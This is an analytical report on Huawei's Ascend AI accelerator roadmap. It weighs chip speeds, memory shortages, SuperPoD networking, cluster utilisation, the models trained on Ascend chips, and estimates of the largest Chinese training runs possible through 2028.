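In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) promised a new generation of chips every year, each with double the computing power of the last. Rotating chairman David Wang brought some of the dates forward at the same event a year later. *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达* (李, 2026) is the fullest account of Wang's speech. The memory figures for the 950PR and 970 come from Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. One PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations a second, and a dash means that these sources give no figure.

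| Chip | Date given in September 2025 | Date given in September 2026 | FP8, PFLOPS | FP4, PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | already on sale | 1 | 2 | 128 GB (not standard HBM) | 1.6 TB/s |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | unchanged | 1 | 2 | 144 GB (also a 96 GB version) | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027, as the 960 | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | up to 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| 960PR | Q4 2027, as the 960 | Q3 2027 | – | 8 | – | – |
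| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | – | 2029 | 8, if speed doubles again | 16, if speed doubles again | – | – |

The "DT" in Huawei's Ascend 960DT stands for decode and training, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960DT has the same speed, memory and bandwidth that Huawei first announced for the 960, so developers who train models are getting the same chip sooner.

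Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, points out that the 960PR's FP4 speed is twice what Huawei had led people to expect. Its FP8 speed may not have doubled, because a designer can add circuits that only speed up the smaller format. Nvidia's B300, for example, is three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8. If the 960PR reaches 2 PFLOPS in FP8, like the 960DT, the extra FP4 speed is useful for serving models but not for training in FP8. Peddie warns that some of Huawei's new numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet.

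The 970's memory is also uncertain. Xu said each new chip would have more memory than its predecessor, but Forrester lists 288 GB for both the 960 and the 970. Huawei was still working out the 970's specifications at the time. The difference greatly affects total compute, as the calculation below shows.

### Ready, launched and shipping in volume

Huawei has roughly kept to its schedule for the 950. The 950PR entered mass production in the first quarter of 2026 as planned, although Xu still described its volumes as small in late September. Huawei planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter. In June, it expected to offer the chip on its cloud service by August, according to WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026). In September, it set later dates for renting out Ascend 950 clusters, with 30 September for China and 30 November for other countries (TechNode's *Huawei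 sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026)). It met the November date, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

Some customers have 950DTs. China Telecom's Shanghai branch and Huawei started a cluster in September with room for up to 1,024 of them, and another began operating in the southern city of Shantou in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The Shantou project cost 1 billion yuan. Reuters reported in September that each chip cost more than 250,000 yuan, so the whole budget would buy fewer than 4,000. The two sites therefore hold about 5,000 chips at most, or 2% of the 240,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026 with Chinese memory. There may be other clusters, but these two are evidence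 only that the chip works, not that Huawei is supplying it in large numbers.

Demand is much larger. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The article also reports that Huawei had raised the chip's price by 60% and told customers that components were in short supply.

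A chip is "ready" when the design works and a factory can make it, and it has "launched" when customers can order it. It adds much to a country's computing power only when it is "shipping in volume", meaning the factory delivers many thousands a month. News reports often treat these stages as the same thing. According to 李, Wang said the 960DT would be "ready" (就绪) in the first quarter of 2027, while AsiaOne reports the same date as a launch. Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, describes the chip as arriving nine months early.

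The systems that customers will buy have moved forward by less than nine months. In 2025, Huawei promised the 960 SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027. It now plans to sell an air-cooled version two quarters earlier, in the second quarter, and a liquid-cooled version in the third. Both are smaller than the original design.

The 960DT will probably ship in volume later still. The 950DT was in its first small cluster by September 2026, and Xu then expected its SuperPoD to ship in volume in late 2026 or early 2027. A similar delay after the first 960 SuperPoDs would put large shipments of the 960DT in the second half of 2027.

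Wang also said in September that 950 SuperPoDs were already in large-scale commercial use. That seems to conflict with Xu's statement later that month that the 950DT SuperPoD was still in testing, but Wang may have been counting smaller systems or ones built from 950PRs. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) was impressed that Huawei had upgraded from the 950 SuperPoD to the 960 in only a year, but that is the time between the two announcements, and Huawei had yet to ship the 950 SuperPoD in volume.

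### How Huawei can double speed on the same process

The 960 has to be twice as fast as the 950 while using the same SMIC process, N+3, and the 970 will probably use the slightly denser N+4. Epoch AI therefore expects most of the improvement to come from more silicon in each package.

Better circuit design could also help, but the 950 gives little reason to expect a large gain. The 910C performs about 800 trillion FP16 operations a second with 1,330 mm² of compute dies. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion in FP8, which should be about 500 trillion in FP16, with 800 mm². Both come to about 0.6 trillion per square millimetre, although the 950's N+3 process is at least as dense as the TSMC process used for most 910Cs. One reason may be that Huawei used some of the 950's area for hardware that makes it easier to program by supporting the style of parallel code that Nvidia's chips run.

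If speed per square millimetre stays the same, the 960DT needs about 1,600 mm² of compute dies, which Huawei could split into two dies of 800 mm² or four of 400 mm². At the defect rate estimated earlier for SMIC, a wafer holds about 65 of the larger dies, but only about eight work, enough for four accelerators. The same wafer yields about 50 good dies of 400 mm², enough for twelve accelerators. The 970 would need roughly 2,700 mm² even with N+4's higher density, or about eight dies of 333 mm².

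Putting more dies and memory in each package also makes assembly failures more likely and more wasteful. A failed 960DT with 288 GB wastes three times as much memory as a failed 950DT with 96 GB. If packaging losses rose from 20% to 30%, Huawei would get an eighth less computing power from the same memory supply. A chip rated twice as fast could then lower Huawei's total output.

### LogicFolding

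Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's density limit is to stack two dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits one circuit between the dies and joins them through dense rows of tiny copper pads, which is called hybrid bonding. The transistors are no smaller, but up to twice as many fit on the same footprint. Some signals also travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long way across the chip, which saves time and power.

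Huawei is trying this first in phones. Its 2026 Kirin processor has two layers in only the most critical parts of the chip. Huawei reports 54% more transistors per square millimetre of footprint, 41% less power and a 13% higher clock speed. A phone can't have the power saving and the higher speed at once, because Huawei measured the saving with the chip running more slowly than its predecessor.

An Ascend die is much harder to stack than a phone die. A stack works only if both dies are free of defects, so if the manufacturer can't choose which dies to pair, the yield of the stack is the yield of one die squared. Epoch AI calculates that with phone dies that have a 70% yield, about half of the stacks would work, but with 800 mm² dies only about 1% would. For dies the size of the 950's, the figure would be about 12%. Pairing only dies that have passed a test would avoid much of this loss, but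 LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, which join each die to the one opposite it whether or not both work. Heat is also a problem, because an Ascend draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor.

Huawei plans three more generations of phone chips with LogicFolding, its two-layer chip design, before it uses the design in an Ascend chip, the 990, in 2030. LogicFolding therefore can't increase the computing power available for training before then. Even after 2030 it won't save many wafers, because each chip needs two layers of silicon.

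### The gap with Nvidia

Nvidia's B300 does 13.5 PFLOPS in FP4, nearly seven times as much as Huawei's 950. Its successor, Rubin, does 35, so Epoch AI projected that the gap would reach about 17.5 times in 2027. That projection compares Rubin with the 950 and predates Huawei's revision. If Huawei keeps to its new dates, the gap will be just under nine times with the 960DT and a little over four times with the 960PR. In 2028, Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack two layers made on a 1.6 nm-class process, giving it nearly four times as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint as SMIC's N+4. Huawei's 970, due the same year, should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 from late 2024. Epoch AI also assumed prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, at which Nvidia's chip offers 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar. At the $37,000 that Reuters reported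 for the 950DT, it offers about six times as much.

### Compute per gigabyte of memory

Suppose that memory is the scarcest input and Huawei has a fixed amount of it for the year. Its output is then:

accelerators = total memory ÷ memory per accelerator

total compute = total memory × (speed per accelerator ÷ memory per accelerator)

A new chip raises total compute only if it is faster per unit of memory. If it doubles both speed and memory, Huawei can make only half as many chips from the same memory supply, and total compute doesn't change.

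Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of 240,000 950DTs with 96 GB each implies about 23 million GB of Chinese HBM in finished accelerators. The table shows what Huawei could build in each design with that much memory, assuming the same packaging losses. A TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second.

| Accelerator | FP8 TFLOPS per GB | Accelerators from 23 million GB | H100-equivalents | Combined memory bandwidth, TB/s |
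|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT, 96 GB | 10.4 | 240,000 | 121,000 | 960,000 |
| 950DT, 144 GB | 6.9 | 160,000 | 81,000 | 640,000 |
| 960DT, 288 GB | 6.9 | 80,000 | 81,000 | 770,000 |
| 970, 288 GB | 13.9 | 80,000 | 162,000 | 1,150,000 |

While memory is the limit, launching the 960DT three quarters early adds nothing to the total peak speed of Huawei's training chips. Replacing the larger 950DT with the 960DT leaves total compute unchanged, and replacing the smaller 96 GB version with a full-size 960DT reduces it by a third. Only the 970 improves on both versions of the 950DT, and it gives just a third more compute than the 96 GB one.

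The 960DT still has advantages. For the same total arithmetic, it provides 20% more memory bandwidth than the larger 950DT, which helps with reinforcement learning. A developer also needs only half as many chips for the same peak speed, and with fewer chips to connect, a training run might use a larger share of that peak.

If the 160,000 accelerators in DeepSeek's plan are the 144 GB version, they need 23 million GB of memory. That is as much as all the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei in 2026, and the forecast already looks too high.

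Huawei describes the 960DT's memory as "up to" 288 GB, so a smaller version is possible. The 950DT reaches 144 GB with four stacks of 36 GB, and the 960DT probably uses eight. With the shorter 24 GB stacks that CXMT is more likely to mass-produce, the 960DT would have 192 GB and 10.4 TFLOPS per gigabyte, the same ratio as the 96 GB 950DT. Total compute again wouldn't change. Bandwidth would be a problem, because each of the eight stacks has to supply 1.2 TB/s to reach 9.6 TB/s, and CXMT's current memory reportedly performs more like standard HBM3, at about 0.8 TB/s. This may be one reason Huawei reportedly wants South Korean memory for the 960DT.

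If the 960PR uses slower, more plentiful memory, as the 950PR does, this arithmetic doesn't apply to it, and SMIC's wafer output would limit its production. Making 750,000 of them a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month if each used twice the 950's silicon, or about 12,500 if the higher FP4 speed requires four times as much. The larger figure is slightly more than SMIC would have left after making Huawei's phone chips, on the low estimate of its capacity. The 960PR could therefore add more to China's total compute than the 960DT, though how much of that is useful for training depends on its FP8 speed and bandwidth.

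### What would prove this wrong

A chip with less memory per unit of compute would raise total compute even during a memory shortage. The 970 would be such a chip if Huawei keeps the 960's 288 GB. Epoch AI projects that Chinese memory will be enough for just under a million H100-equivalents in 2028, assuming it goes into 960s. The same memory in 970s would be enough for nearly 2 million. The only date Huawei has given for the 970 is the fourth quarter of 2028, so most of the gain would probably come in 2029. If Huawei gives the 970 twice as much memory as the 960, there would be no gain.

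Huawei could also cut memory further. Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB for its Rubin Ultra, down from the 1 TB in early reports. A 970 with 144 GB and half the announced bandwidth would need about 560 operations per byte to run at full speed, slightly fewer than the H100. It would be reasonable for training on text, though poor for decoding. Huawei puts so much memory on its DT chips partly because customers also use them to serve models.

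SMIC might not be able to supply enough silicon for such chips. At the defect rate used above, a million 960DTs a year take about 8,000 wafers a month, and a million 970s take about 11,000. The same memory would be enough for 2 million 970s with 144 GB each, which would take about 22,000 wafers a month. That exceeds the low estimate of SMIC's entire advanced output but is well within SemiAnalysis's forecast of 80,000 for 2027. If SemiAnalysis is right and Huawei can package that many chips, Huawei could make almost 4 million H100-equivalents from memory that Epoch AI calculates is enough for one million. The claim that the roadmap can't raise total compute therefore depends on Huawei's design choices as well as on the memory shortage.

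The claim would also fail if memory stopped being the scarcest input. In that case, the price difference between the 950DT and the 950PR should shrink, and CXMT should have HBM it can't sell. The 60% price rise for the 950DT suggests that neither had happened by September 2026.

If the total computing power of Huawei's HBM-based accelerators grows faster than its memory supply in 2027, better chip design is adding to output. A rise in shipments alone could easily be misleading, because Huawei has reportedly asked some 960DT customers to find memory themselves. If they succeed, output will rise after the 960DT launches because Huawei has more memory, even though the new chip gets no more computing power from each gigabyte.

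## How well large Ascend clusters train models

A cluster's peak speed is the sum of its chips' speeds, but a training run uses only part of it. In 2025, Huawei engineers reported using 30% of the peak for one model on about 6,000 Ascend chips, and more than 50% for a simpler one on about 8,000. Huawei now says clusters of 100,000 chips can reach 35%, though it hasn't published a test showing this. The best-documented large run of 2026 used 8,192 chips.

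### Why a cluster delivers less than its summed speed

A training run consists of many short steps. In each step, every chip calculates its share of the work, the chips exchange results, and all of them wait for the exchange to finish. *Many Processors, Still One Computer* (2026), by Liao, chief scientist at Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, describes the cost of such a step.

step time = slowest chip's calculation + (data exchanged ÷ network speed) + synchronisation

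Adding chips shortens the calculation, because each chip has less to do. The other two terms don't shrink in proportion, so they take up a growing share of each step. Developers save some of this time by letting chips calculate while data is still moving.

How long chips wait depends on how developers divide the model. They can split a matrix calculation across a few chips, which then exchange results several times in every layer. They can put different layers on different chips, in a pipeline, but the later chips sit idle at the start of a batch and the earlier ones at the end. They can also give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text, and combine the corrections once per step. Large runs use all three methods together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the idle time at 15–25% for a pipeline with four stages. It also says that on a cluster of 512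 GPUs, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower, because the data has to cross congested parts of the network.

Training also loses time to failures. Liao describes broken links and modules as routine in clusters of tens of thousands of accelerators, and one missing chip can stop all the others. The developer then has to restart from a saved copy of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation on Nvidia's B300s as 21% in steady operation, but 18% when the slow period after each restart is included.

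Utilisation is the arithmetic the model needs divided by the arithmetic the hardware could have done in the same time. Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 800 trillion operations a second, train a model with 20 billion active parameters. At six operations per parameter, each token needs 120 billion operations. If the cluster processes 2 million tokens a second, it does 240 quadrillion useful operations a second out of a possible 800 quadrillion, so its utilisation is 30%. Operations that chips repeat to save memory don't count as useful.

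A chip that runs at a higher percentage of its peak can still be slower. A B300 at 21% of its 16-bit peak does about 470 trillion useful operations a second, while a 910C at 30% does about 240 trillion.

### UnifiedBus and the 384-chip SuperPoD

Huawei tries to reduce the waiting by putting far more chips on its fastest network than Nvidia does. Its first large system to do this, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei rents it out as CloudMatrix384. The chips sit in 48 servers of eight, spread across 12 racks, and four more racks hold network switches. One level of switches connects the chips within a server, and a second level connects the servers. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that crossing between servers adds less than a microsecond of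 delay.

Researchers count the chips in this system in two ways. *StrataCL* (2026) counts eight 910Cs in each server, as Huawei does, while *IndexServe* (2026) counts 16, because it treats each of the 910C's two dies as a separate processor (an NPU, in Huawei's terms). Counted the second way, a 384-chip SuperPoD has 768 NPUs. A paper that reports training on "8,000 NPUs" could therefore mean 4,000 910C chips.

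The chips communicate through UnifiedBus, a protocol Huawei designed to work both inside a rack and between racks. Nvidia's systems use one protocol inside the rack and another outside it. Liao told 虎嗅网, in *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货* (2026), that converting between them takes at least a microsecond. With UnifiedBus, passing from the inner network to the outer one takes about 150 nanoseconds.

UnifiedBus also lets a chip read and write memory elsewhere in the SuperPoD with ordinary load and store instructions, instead of sending a message and waiting for a reply. *OpenURMA* (2026), an independent implementation of the published specification, explains how this works. A conventional network controller keeps a separate record for every pairing of an application with a remote machine, and in a large cluster these records no longer fit in its own memory. UnifiedBus tracks applications and connections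 separately, so it needs far fewer records, and the controller can sit on the processor's internal bus, where load and store instructions reach it directly.

Huawei's current systems still use separate networks for different kinds of traffic, so Epoch AI cautions against taking the idea of a single protocol literally. In CloudMatrix384, UnifiedBus connects chips within the SuperPoD, but traffic between SuperPoDs uses RDMA, an older method for moving data between the memories of different machines. A training run on 8,192 910Cs would need at least 22 of these SuperPoDs, so it would still depend on the slower RDMA network.

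### The 8,192-chip SuperPoD and Nvidia's racks

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is supposed to connect all 8,192 of its chips through UnifiedBus. Xu announced it in 2025 as a system of 160 cabinets connected by optical links and covering 1,000 square metres. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024 chips, and another layer of switches connects eight groups.

Nvidia's NVL72 rack has only 72 chips, but all of them can send data at the full 900 gigabytes a second at once. Between racks, the speed per chip falls to 100 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia's customers arrange their software to keep chips that communicate heavily in the same rack.

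The speed of the connection between two chips in the Atlas 950 depends on where they are, though it doesn't drop suddenly at the edge of a rack. Epoch AI explains that Huawei's figure, equivalent to 1 terabyte a second in each direction, is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network. Data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

Huawei doesn't publish the two figures that would show how serious this is: the bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half when every chip is sending, and the bandwidth between specific pairs of chips. Neither can be worked out from the 16 petabytes a second in Xu's speech, which is 8,192 chips multiplied by 2 terabytes a second, counting both directions.

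Huawei's slower chips need less network bandwidth to stay busy. A 950 has about 1 terabyte a second of fast network bandwidth per PFLOPS of FP8 speed, compared with 0.2 for a B300, so even a congested layered network might be fast enough. But a developer needs more than four 950s to match the FP8 speed of one B300, and splitting the same model across more chips means they must exchange more data.

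Mixture-of-experts models are probably the best suited to a large SuperPoD. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The chips exchange many very small messages, so communication speed depends more on how quickly a chip can send and receive each message than on the bandwidth of its links.

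Xu said that the Atlas 950 SuperPoD would train models at 4.91 million tokens a second, 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system. This projection shows little about utilisation, because Xu gave neither the number format nor the model. If the new chips use FP8 and the old ones FP16, the larger system's peak speed is 27 times as high, so it would make worse use of its chips than the smaller one. If both use 16-bit numbers, its peak is only about 14 times as high, so it would make better use of them.

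The systems Huawei has shown so far are smaller than the full 8,192-chip design. At an industry conference in Jinan in October 2026, it planned to exhibit 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That is one of the design's eight groups, so the exhibit would not test how the top layer of switches handles traffic.

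### Why the 960 SuperPoD shrank

In 2025, Xu promised a SuperPoD of 15,488 Ascend 960 chips, but the one Huawei announced a year later has 4,096. It matches the full Atlas 950 SuperPoD's FP8 speed of 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) because each chip is twice as fast as a 950 chip. Its new optical engines sit about 5 centimetres from the compute chip and convert its signals to light. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that 5,500 of these engines replace 40,000 ordinary optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts.

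Experts quoted by the Taiwanese news outlet 三立新聞網, in *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026), attributed the smaller size to Huawei's limited production capacity and shortage of HBM. At 288 GB per chip, a 15,488-chip system would need about 4.5 million GB, a fifth of all the Chinese HBM in Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei's 2026 accelerators. But a shortage that limits how many chips Huawei can sell doesn't require it to lower the maximum size of a system. Huawei could have kept the larger design and sold it partly filled, as it seems to be doing with the Atlas 950.

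Engineering may explain the change better. Liao writes that the number of chips within one hop of each other equals the number of ports on a switch times the number on a chip, and that the most frequent exchanges should stay within this group. A SuperPoD larger than this gains less from each added chip. Large systems are also difficult to assemble, and Nvidia had manufacturing problems with racks of only 72 chips. Huawei says the new SuperPoD runs twice as long without a fault, perhaps partly because it has fewer parts that can break.

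The larger version may also still exist. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) refers to 15,488-chip clusters with 120 EFLOPS. That speed doesn't fit the 960DT, since 15,488 of them would reach only 62 EFLOPS in FP4. The same number of 960PRs, at 8 PFLOPS each, would reach 124 EFLOPS. Huawei may be planning a larger system for the 960PR, or Shilov may have combined last year's cluster size with this year's chip speed.

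### Clusters of 100,000 chips and more

Yang Chaobin, who heads Huawei's telecoms and computing business, said in September 2026 that UnifiedBus raises utilisation on a 100,000-chip cluster from 20% to 35%, according to 李. At 35%, 100,000 chips would do as much useful work as 175,000 at 20%.

Little evidence supports the claim. 李's account of the speech gives no model, chip type, number format or length of run, and doesn't make clear whether anyone measured the 35%. Huawei can't have measured it on 100,000 of its newest chips, because the 950DT SuperPoD was still in testing and the 960DT wasn't ready. It could conceivably have run a test on older chips, since its data centre in Inner Mongolia, described earlier, could hold about 105,000 accelerators if they were all 910Cs.

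If the 35% figure comes from a simulation, it is probably somewhat too high. In *Pangu Ultra MoE*, Huawei's Pangu Team (2025) simulated a training step on about 6,000 chips and got 15.5 seconds, but the real step took 17.2. The team attributes the difference to idealised assumptions, such as perfectly divided work. An error of the same size would reduce 35% to about 31%, and the error could be larger in a simulation of 100,000 chips.

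The starting figure of 20% is much easier to believe because it is close to the 18.9% that the Pangu team measured before improving its software, and to the 21% in the Beam report. The 35% is harder to judge. Huawei reported more than 50% in 2025 for the similarly named Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model trained on 8,192 Ascend NPUs. But that model is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token, so its chips didn't have to exchange data for experts. For a mixture-of-experts model, the Pangu team reached 30.0%, on a cluster about a sixteenth of the size.

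Reliability is also harder to maintain at this size. Huawei promises that a 960 SuperPoD will be available 99.8% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips needs 25 SuperPoDs, and if they fail independently, all 25 will be working only about 95% of the time. A developer can keep spare machines ready, but each failure still interrupts the run.

Huawei has also announced maximum sizes far above 100,000, and they don't all describe the same thing:

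- 524,288 chips is the size of the Atlas 950 SuperCluster that Xu announced in 2025, made up of 64 full SuperPoDs.
- 512,000 chips is the largest network Huawei described for the 960 in September 2026. A simpler version, in which every chip connects to a single two-level network, supports 32,000. The larger one spreads each chip's links over several parallel networks.
- One million is the number of processors that Yang said UnifiedBus can support in one cluster. Xu had also promised a 960 SuperCluster of more than a million chips in 2025.

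The two figures are compatible if 512,000 is the limit of the 960's network design and one million is the limit of the protocol. The largest cluster Huawei offers for the 960 would then be about half the size Xu promised.

These numbers don't show that such a cluster exists. At 288 GB each, 512,000 960DTs would need about 147 million GB of HBM, more than six times what Epoch AI forecast Huawei would get from Chinese suppliers in 2026. Liao writes that a system of about 256,000 nodes is "now being deployed". He told 虎嗅网 that Huawei chose this size to suit models of 10 to 40 trillion parameters and the power that one site can draw from the grid. If each node is a 950DT, the system would need more than the 240,000 that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make with Chinese memory in 2026. Any deployment must therefore be at an early stage or rely heavily on other chips or foreign memory.

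### What developers have trained on Ascend

News reports that a model "runs on" or "was trained on" Huawei chips may refer to pretraining, post-training or serving. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses trillions of tokens. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, adjusts a model that already works and usually needs far less computation. Serving only runs the finished model. Success at serving is little evidence that a cluster can handle pretraining, because a single fault during pretraining can stop the whole cluster and small numerical errors can build up over months.

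The clearest measurements come from Huawei's own models. The Pangu team trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30.0% utilisation, up from 18.9% in an earlier setup with about 4,000 chips. Total throughput rose from 610,000 to 1.46 million tokens a second. Throughput per chip rose by a factor of about 1.6, which matches the reported rise in utilisation.

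The team got this improvement mostly through software. It changed how chips exchange data about experts so that less crosses between servers, and it scheduled the exchanges to overlap with calculation. It saved memory by recomputing only selected intermediate results and moving others temporarily to the servers' main memory. It also predicted which experts would be busiest and moved them between chips to even out the load. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that some of the same methods raised utilisation by 35% in relative terms for a smaller model.

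The Pangu team also simulated about 10,000 model designs to choose one that suits the hardware. It found, for instance, that a model with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than one with 66. Ascend chips can do a lot of arithmetic relative to their network and memory bandwidth, which favours wide layers. A developer who wants a different design may get lower utilisation.

China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has the longest public record of training on Ascend chips outside Huawei. It trained an early version of its TeleChat model on 640 Nvidia A100s, then moved to a cluster of about 8,000 Ascend NPUs, according to the *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025). That cluster had eight chips per server and an ordinary Ethernet-based network between servers, so developers could train on thousands of Ascend chips before SuperPoDs were available. The *Training Report of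 TeleChat3-MoE* (2025) describes models of up to a trillion parameters that China Telecom had trained on Ascend by December 2025.

Xing4.1-Preview, released in November 2026, has 285 billion parameters and uses 17 billion of them for each token. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) states that pretraining ran on 8,192 910C cards. 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026) adds that all the training took place on Ascend, and that the model came joint third for AI agents and third for coding in a Chinese benchmark that month. This is good evidence that a useful model can be trained from scratch on Ascend chips. It is weaker evidence about scale, because the number of processors had hardly changed since mid-2025, although each 910C is considerably faster than its predecessor. By SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2025 output, 8,192 cards is a little over 1% of the 910Cs Huawei shipped that year.

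The main recorded failure is DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Huawei and China Telecom have pretrained models on Ascend, but DeepSeek's failure suggests that a very skilled outside team couldn't easily move its own model and methods to the chips.

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team including Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei chips, adjusting all 1.6 trillion parameters with utilisation above 30% (金融界, *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型*, 2026). DeepSeek had already pretrained the model, so "successfully trained" in the article's headline refers only to post-training. The work used about 1,000 910Cs (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). These would fit in three SuperPoDs,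 so the result is weak evidence of the utilisation that a cluster of 10,000 or more would reach.

The largest claimed run is also the least certain. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, reports that Meituan trained its 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0 without Nvidia hardware, and credits Huawei's chips. This is probably the model mentioned earlier, which Meituan says it trained on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham leaves open whether that claim is plausible. If all 50,000 were Ascend chips, the run used about six times as many as China Telecom's.

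| Model and developer | Reported | Type of work | Chips and utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra (dense), Huawei | 2025 | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend NPUs at more than 50% |
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei | May 2025 | Pretraining and post-training | About 6,000 Ascend NPUs at 30.0% |
| TeleChat2 family, China Telecom | July 2025 | Pretraining | Up to about 8,000 Ascend NPUs |
| R2, DeepSeek | By 2026 | Attempted training | No completed run |
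| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen team | June 2026 | Post-training only | About 1,000 910Cs at more than 30% |
| LongCat-2.0, Meituan | July 2026 | Claimed pretraining | 50,000 domestic accelerators |
| Xing4.1-Preview, China Telecom | November 2026 | Pretraining and post-training | 8,192 910Cs |

### CANN and its gap with CUDA

CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is the set of compilers and libraries that turns a developer's program into instructions for an Ascend chip. A new kind of layer needs its own code, called a kernel, which has to be fast because a slow one can leave thousands of chips idle. For Nvidia's chips, that kernel often exists already or is fairly easy to write, but for Ascend, the developer may have to write it with Huawei's help.

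Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Nvidia also benefits because leading AI companies push its chips to their limits, find the problems and help fix them. Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei now that they have fewer Nvidia chips, but Epoch AI notes that they still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

Some signs suggest the gap is narrowing. Xu promised in 2025 to open most of CANN's source code by the end of that year, and Epoch AI reports that Huawei has since released many of CANN's components. Outside programmers can now fix problems without waiting for Huawei. Huawei says that more than 5,000 developers use CANN each month and that 61% of them work outside the company. This is the first time outsiders have been the majority, though they still number only about 3,000.

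A change in how developers write kernels may matter more. In newer languages such as Triton and TileLang, the programmer describes a calculation on small blocks of data, and a compiler produces the code for a particular chip. Liao writes that DeepSeek has adopted TileLang as a primary way to develop software, and Huawei has its own language, PyPTO. Liao told 虎嗅网 that leading developers care less about CUDA than they did two years ago. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the reasoning is plausible, since code that isn't tied to CUDA is easier to move to other chips. That code will still run slowly on Ascend if the compiler is poor.

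In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (June 2026) described Chinese chipmakers as successful at serving models but struggling with training. Huawei has contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM, a popular program for serving models, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. The mechanism makes Ascend chips easier to use after training but doesn't help with pretraining.

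China Telecom's reports describe the engineering that training on Ascend still requires. Its engineers developed procedures to check that calculations on the chips were accurate. For the Xing4 model, they tested how the model's depth and width affected speed on Ascend, and reserved processor cores so that the host computers wouldn't delay the accelerators. A company with a large engineering team and years of experience can do this, but a developer switching from Nvidia has to learn it during an expensive run.

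The 950 will require redoing some of this work because it adds FP8 and a new programming style. Xu told Huxiu that the 950DT had performed very well in training tests, and that he expected developers to train many models on it from 2027.

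## The largest training run domestic chips would allow through 2028

If Chinese memory makers are about six months late, one developer could probably do a training run of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on Huawei chips in 2028. If everything goes well, the figure rises to about 1.4 × 10²⁷. The largest known run on Chinese chips so far used about 10²⁵. Huawei had sold enough accelerators by early 2026 for a run more than ten times that size, so something other than chip supply has kept domestic runs small until now.

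### The calculation

A training run's compute is the number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds, and each 950DT has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 of them would perform 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ operations, or about 3 × 10²⁶. The 960DT is twice as fast, so the same number would reach 6 × 10²⁶. The largest 960 cluster in Huawei's plans has 512,000 chips and would reach about 3 × 10²⁷.

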